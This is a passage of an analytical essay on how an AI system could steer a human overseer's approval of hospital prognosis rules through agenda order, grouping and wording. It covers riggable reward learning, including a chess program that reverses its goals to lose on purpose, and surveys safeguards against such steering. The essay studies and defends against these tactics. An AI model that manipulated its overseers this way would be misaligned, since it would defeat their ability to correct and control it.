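When we ask her also matters. If approving P leads the overseer to care more about honesty, she may later be grateful to the partisan system. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses this problem, which L. A. Paul and Sunstein had raised. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. The hospital could avoid this by asking the overseer, before she sees any rules, whether a system may choose the order that gives its own favourite the best chance.

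### When every option is permissible

*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes a patient called Thomas who is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he could lose if he doesn't, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, and he agrees with that too. Either way, Thomas thinks he is better off.

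One could argue from such cases that the partisan system wronged nobody. P was admissible, the options had to come in some order, and the overseer could have tossed a coin. She is content with P and cannot name another rule she preferred. Sunstein does not draw this conclusion. He thinks people's own judgments rule out some outcomes without selecting one, and that choosing between Thomas's two worlds requires some assessment of his welfare. He suggests looking at what informed people select when they have to choose actively.

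Noggle answers the point about unavoidable influence with an example. Jones is on a packed subway train, where he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. But the comparison is imperfect, because the rival clearly wanted to stay on the train, while the overseer had no such preference between P and Q.

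Sarah Raskoff argues in the Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) that people exercise *formative autonomy* when they fill gaps in their preferences, either by working out how much each value should count or by choosing who they want to become. Her examples include deciding whether to accept a life-saving treatment that violates one's religious convictions. A nudge might fail to respect that autonomy even if it leads to an option the person could reasonably have chosen. This seems right when an overseer is trying to work out how honesty weighs against kindness. It is less convincing if the overseer was about to toss a coin, because she was not going to settle how the two values compare.

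Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. The hospital appointed the overseer so that the AI system's preferences would not decide what patients hear, and the partisan system defeats that purpose even if P is permissible and she is happy with it. So the argument that steering wrongs nobody is weaker for an overseer than for someone making a private choice, and weaker still if the system steers her the same way in every decision.

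### Options that win under every agenda

A narrower question is whether the agenda left the overseer worse off. Economists have a test for this that does not require guessing at her true preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count option A as better than option B only if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the order, wording or default.

Take an overseer who compares rules by counting how many of her values favour each, and suppose she picks P when she sees all three together:

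| Rules shown | Her choice |
| --- | --- |
| P and Q | P |
| Q and R | Q |
| P and R | R |
| P, Q and R | P |

She never chooses Q when P is available, or R when Q is available, so P counts as better than Q, and Q as better than R. But she chooses R when she sees only P and R, and P when she sees all three, so P and R stay unranked. This breaks the cycle in her pairwise choices. The test can never produce a cycle, because if P, Q and R each counted as worse than another, she could never choose any of them from the full set, and she has to choose something.

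The test could also include agendas in which she compares two rules and then compares the winner with the third. The rule held back until last always wins, so each of the three wins under some agenda while the other two are available. With these agendas included, the test ranks none of P, Q and R above another, and neither hospital's overseer counts as worse off with P.

It can still rank a rule above the same rule without the family summary, provided she never chooses the version without the summary when both are available. A money pump may remove even this ranking. Suppose she knows both offers in advance and goes from A to B to A−. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the sequence as one choice among the three rules, so she has chosen A− while A was available, and A no longer counts as better than A−.

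The economists therefore allow analysts to leave out some situations, including those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". But analysts then need a separate account of manipulation to identify those situations. The economists' clearest criterion excludes choices in which someone misunderstood what the options were. Whichever system had asked her, that might exclude an overseer's choice between Q and R if she didn't realise that P was still to come.

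The test also passes the compromise rule C, which no single weighting would select over both A and B. The overseer can choose C over A in one pair and C over B in another, so neither A nor B counts as better than C. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. They think strawberry could still be the shopper's best option. That is reasonable for someone overwhelmed by thirty jams, but less convincing for an overseer who has only three rules to compare.

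The test cannot distinguish the clarity system from the partisan one because it uses only people's choices, and the two overseers faced the same questions and gave the same answers.

### A system that picks its own questions

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies AI systems that learn what their goal should be while pursuing it. It calls the learning process *riggable* if the system's actions can shift, in expectation, what it will conclude about the goal.

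In one example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will treat one parent's answer as final. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. If banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her meant losing a point whichever career followed, because 9 is still more than 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the child can only discover an answer that was already fixed, and the process is *uninfluenceable*.

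The same definition applies to the prognosis rules. Suppose the overseer answers each question by whichever of her three values comes to mind, with each equally likely, and the system takes the rule she ends up with as its goal. The system decides which two rules she compares first:

| First question | Chance of P | Chance of Q | Chance of R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q or R | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
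| P or R | 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| P or Q | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |

The process would be unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the possible conclusions were the same whatever the system did. Answers could still change what the system believes, but its choice of questions could not shift that average. Here it can, so the process is riggable. If the overseer had settled on fixed scores that favoured P, every row would give P with certainty, and the system could not rig the result.

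A system might exploit this even if it has no view about what patients should hear. Suppose P is the easiest rule to carry out, so the system can earn 10 points if its goal is P but only 1 if its goal is Q or R. Asking "Q or R?" first earns it 6 points on average, while starting with either of the other questions earns it 3. It would therefore choose the same order as the partisan system, simply to get a goal on which it can score well.

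An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that learns from a coin flip whether it will play White or Black, and whose goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can reverse the goals so that it is rewarded for losing. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

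Questions could, in principle, merely reveal an overseer's hidden ranking. But if her preferences are incomplete, she has no ranking to reveal, and the questions may help create one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The clarity system's questions are as riggable as the partisan system's. Riggable questions give a system an opportunity to steer, but whether it does so depends on what it is trying to achieve.

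### Small suggestions that change values

A system might also narrow someone's choices without trying to. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulated a person repeatedly choosing among four options with equal long-run rewards. When only random events changed how much the person valued each option, the person kept choosing all four regularly over 10,000 steps.

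The researchers then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most. Each recommendation also raised that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. The person came to rely on a single option.

A rough calculation suggests why such a small push matters. If each random change is one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically leave a value about 100 units from where it started. Adding a push of 1/200 of a unit in the same direction each time moves the value another 50 units that way. In the simulation, the push also reinforced itself, because an option that had gained value was more likely to be recommended again. The options narrowed less, but still narrowed, when the AI system knew only the person's original values. A hard limit on the system's influence kept them open.

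Mitelut and colleagues assumed the most important step, that a recommendation makes a person value the option more. They also gave the simulated person no way to notice and resist the influence. The simulation therefore shows how small, consistent pushes could accumulate, but gives no evidence that an overseer's values would respond this way.

The simulated AI system told the truth and had no aim except to recommend what the person valued, so it was more like the clarity system than the partisan one. Noggle raises a similar question about software that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever produces the most purchases or votes. It may end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it deliberately. Some philosophers might say that nothing without intentions can manipulate anyone. We could instead call the software manipulative if its designers took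 too little care to prevent such influence.

The standard of care seems more useful for overseers, because a hospital may be unable to tell what an AI system is aiming at but can find out whether anyone tested the effects of its questions. Even the clarity system could be at fault by that standard if its designers never checked whether presenting P last gave P an advantage.

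## Safeguards, and whether settling the conflict first would help

A hospital can control how an AI system presents choices to an overseer, whatever the system's aims. Each safeguard discussed here weakens only some of the agenda setter's means of influence (order, wording and grouping), so a hospital would probably need several.

### Showing every option at once

If the overseer sees P, Q and R on one page before she answers anything, the system can't hold one rule back until its rivals have lost. She is also less likely to end up with the compromise rule C, which is worse than at least one of A and B under any weighting.

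This limits grouping and some kinds of ordering, but it doesn't determine a winner when the overseer's preferences form a cycle. Such an overseer might choose the rule that is listed first or described most appealingly, and the system controls both the order and the descriptions.

Showing every option on one page also gives the system new ways to influence people. Decoys and Unger's extra options work only if people see them, and the system could use a requirement to show every option to justify adding some. Longer lists are also harder to use. With hundreds of options, as in Levine and Plott's flying club, someone would still have to group or shortlist them.

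"Every option" also includes only the options somebody has drafted, so the system could still show B− and never mention B. Changing the order or layout of the options can't fix this. In the model Ali and colleagues used to show how much a setter can achieve, only the setter can make proposals. A hospital could probably reduce the system's power by letting nurses, patients or a second AI system propose their own rules.

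### Asking more than once

The hospital could also ask the overseer several times, holding back a different rule each time and describing each rule in more than one accurate way. If she always approves the same rule, the agenda probably didn't determine her choice. If her answers differ, the hospital should treat the question as unsettled instead of accepting her latest answer.

This would catch many unsettled overseers. An overseer who answers each question by whichever of her three values comes to mind would approve the same rule under all three orders only about 8% of the time, if she answered afresh each time. In practice, she may remember her first answer and repeat it, so leaving some days between rounds would help.

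Moral judgments also change when the agenda stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, and asked whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings were different the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

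Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. When 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds. Some of the rest may be measurement error, since people may take an online survey less seriously than a real decision.

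A hospital that got different answers under two orders therefore couldn't assume the order caused the difference. It would have to repeat one of the orders unchanged to see how often the overseer's answers vary anyway.

Asking in both wordings may bring answers closer to an even split, as in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second disease problem, but an even split doesn't show which programme is better. If the overseer approves rule R when the system describes it as "patients decide when to hear" but rejects it when the description is "patients hear nothing until they ask", the hospital learns that she is torn, but not whether to adopt the rule.

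Repeated questions also take up time and attention. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but they were still unsure whether their feedback had any effect.

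Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but an overseer who must answer the same question six times might well start approving whatever she is shown. Gaube and colleagues include time and resources among the factors effective oversight depends on. It seems sensible to save repeated questions for decisions that affect many people, as the prognosis rule does.

### Random order

Drawing the order at random takes much less work, and software outside the AI system can do it. An overseer who answers by whichever value comes to mind has a five in nine chance of approving the rule held back until last. If the hospital chooses that rule at random, each of the three rules has a one in three chance of being approved, and the system can no longer favour P by choosing the order.

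If the order is random, her answer depends on it as much as before, but the order no longer favours anyone. Over many decisions, the effects should roughly cancel out. But the hospital chooses its prognosis rule only once, so a random order would leave that choice partly to chance.

Randomizing the order can also work less well than showing all the options at once. Suppose the overseer compares rules A, B and C in pairs, using a new weighting of honesty and kindness for each comparison. She ends up with C 16% of the time if it is in the first pair and 40% of the time if it comes last, so a random order would lead her to C 24% of the time. If she saw all three rules together and applied a single weighting, she would never choose C.

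Even if the order is random, the system still decides which rules go on the list. Suppose an overseer finds every rule acceptable, so she approves the first one she reads. If the list is P, Q and R in random order, she has a one in three chance of approving P. If the system adds two near-copies of P, she will approve some version of P 60% of the time.

Another drawback of random order is that it prevents anyone from deliberately choosing a helpful order. The clarity system put Q and R together because they were easy to compare, and a random draw would often separate them.

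### Letting someone else set the agenda

The overseer could set her own agenda by writing down, before she sees any rules, what she wants to compare and in what order. That order might still sway her, but nobody would have chosen it to get a particular rule approved. But she would need to know enough about the problem to ask good questions, and the hospital may be using an AI system partly because she lacks that knowledge.

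Alternatively, setters with opposed aims could share the agenda. This mainly addresses wording, because each side can challenge the other's description. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) studied opinions about urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small ones in studies where frames competed.

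AI systems can compete through debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person or another model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. The table shows how often they were right in three of the set-ups.

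| Set-up | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped people, but a single adviser did not. Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. A hospital that wants the benefit of debate should probably have people judge it.

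These questions all had factual answers, whereas a debate between P and Q would be about how much honesty and kindness should count. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral and other subjective questions, with an AI model as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, so order can still influence a debate's result. The remedy is to have both sides write at the same time and show the judge their arguments in both orders.

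The debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given before the debate. If both debaters are copies of a model that favours P, the one arguing for P may have an advantage. An adversarial format may not be enough unless the systems really have different aims.

Debate doesn't control how options are grouped either. A debate between P and Q leaves out R, so whoever chooses the topic sets part of the agenda. If the debaters can propose alternatives and the preferences form a cycle, they have no natural place to stop, because R beats P, Q beats R, and P beats Q again.

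### Reopening earlier choices

A right to reopen decisions may help, since a committee's agenda setter generally has less power when no vote is final. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2011) explain that voters then protect each other's benefits to maintain their own bargaining positions.

An overseer would get similar protection only if she looked ahead and refused rules she expected to lead to something worse. It also matters who controls the right to reopen a rule. In Ali and colleagues' four-option example, the setter gets a better result with each extra vote, up to three. Two scheduled reviews in which the system proposes the alternatives could therefore leave an overseer worse off than a single final decision. It would be safer to let her decide when to reopen a rule and what to compare it with.

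A second look can also help her find inconsistencies in her judgments, as it did for people who rated equivalent cases twice in *Fallible but improvable*. One group saw the cases one at a time, another saw them side by side, and a third saw them side by side after being shown their earlier answers and asked whether these were consistent.

| Second round | Average fall in inconsistency | Initial inconsistencies fully resolved |
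| --- | --- | --- |
| One case at a time | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side, with the prompt | 48% | 51% |

The prompt added little. Inconsistency fell further with it, but the extra fall could be due to chance (p = 0.069), and the share of inconsistencies that people fully resolved did not rise. People who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to act on it, but some of them did nothing, and some other people became more consistent without recognising the problem.

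Across all three groups, people reduced 63% of their initial inconsistencies, left 30% unchanged and increased 7%. Some of the reductions could come from careless answers, since two ratings that happen to be far apart will often be closer the next time. But the average inconsistency across all the pairs also fell, from 5.16 to 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 25. Carelessness alone would not lower that average, so the second look did help.

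An overseer might gain more from seeing related judgments on one page than from a reminder to be consistent. But she can resolve an inconsistency by changing either judgment. If she has approved Q for cancer patients and rejected it for heart patients, she could approve it for both or reject it for both. A system that chooses which of her past decisions to show together might influence which one she changes.

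Reopening decisions also causes practical problems. Staff would have to learn a new rule each time, and patients with the same prognosis could get different treatment depending on the month.

### Allowing "undecided" or a compromise

An overseer who has to approve one rule can't tell the hospital that she is torn. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, tested what happens when people may skip a moral dilemma. Moral norms and good consequences favoured the same answer in some dilemmas and different answers in others, for example when sacrificing one person would save five.

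In one experiment with 605 participants, about half could skip dilemmas. They skipped more often when norms and consequences conflicted, and those who skipped these dilemmas mostly felt torn. Participants who could skip but chose an answer were somewhat more confident than those who had to choose. The least certain people may have skipped, so this doesn't show that the option made anyone more certain. It does suggest that an approval is more informative to the hospital if the overseer could have said "undecided".

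The wording of the instructions affected how often people skipped. In another experiment, with 1,013 people, some participants read that answering was better than skipping, and that people skip at most 10% of the time in a typical scenario where they are undecided. Others read that skipping was better than answering mistakenly, and that people skip at least 25% of the time. For dilemmas with a conflict, participants skipped 2% of the time with the discouraging instructions and 13% with the encouraging ones. The hospital should therefore write these instructions itself.

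The hospital also has to decide what happens when the overseer says "undecided". If current practice continues, a system that favours current practice only has to keep her undecided. If the system's recommendation takes effect, keeping her undecided lets the system impose any rule it recommends. The hospital could instead ask another overseer or choose by lot among the rules she considers acceptable. Asking someone else takes time, which is a problem when the hospital wants an answer this week, and patients may dislike a rule chosen by lottery.

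Rule C, the compromise, was worse on average than a coin flip between A and B. The overseer should therefore compare a compromise with all the rules it would replace, particularly if the system drafted it.

### Should the overseer settle the conflict first?

All these safeguards leave the conflict in place. A more ambitious proposal has the overseer decide how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness before the system shows her any rules. If she then scores each rule by those weights, the system gains nothing by reordering the rules or presenting them in pairs.

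Her weights can be approximate. To choose between A and B, she only needs to decide whether honesty deserves more than half the weight. Even random weights would protect her against reordering, provided she stuck to them. The system could still leave out rules or use wording that changed how many points she gave each one, but it would have lost much of its power. People can apply steady weights. Most participants in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemmas made choices that were consistent with each other, at least while the situation stayed the same.

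The main objection is that people usually settle their values by thinking about cases. Many moral philosophers use a method called *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person compares judgments about cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. Somebody has to choose the cases and their order, and if the AI system does this, it could steer how the conflict is settled.

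The result would then last. Suppose the system leads the overseer to give honesty a weight of 0.55 when she would otherwise have given it 0.45. She will now prefer A to B in every later decision without further steering. If she had left the conflict unsettled, the system would have to steer her again each time, and she or a colleague might notice the pattern.

Those who want the overseer to settle her value conflict first can answer that nobody has shown it is easy to change someone's principles through the order of cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, the order seemed to change which principle philosophers endorsed, but the effect did not appear in their 2015 study. The hospital could also keep the AI system out of the process. Staff could draw cases at random from past patients, and the overseer could write down her weights before the system drafted anything. Colleagues could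 then question the weights, which is much easier than finding a bias across a hundred separate approvals.

Opponents can reply that her weights may not stay settled. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that reflective equilibrium can't achieve coherence if someone makes incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances, and 14% of their participants' ratings changed sides within about a week. Writing the weights down would keep them from changing, but it might also commit her to what she happened to think that day. Feeling that her view is settled isn't enough either, since philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were no less sensitive to order.

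If her preferences really are incomplete, she has no correct weights to discover, and requiring numbers would make her claim more precision than she has. Suspending judgment, as Levi advises, would reflect her position better, but it leaves the system free to steer many separate decisions in the same direction. Drawing lots would prevent this, as long as the system did not also control which rules went into the draw.

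The case for settling the conflict first is therefore stronger when it will recur often and the overseer has time to think before the system is involved. Even then, she should probably treat the weights as provisional and be free to reopen them with cases the system did not choose. For a single decision due this week, she may do better to leave the conflict open, look at all the rules together, and draw lots among those she finds acceptable if she still can't rank them.
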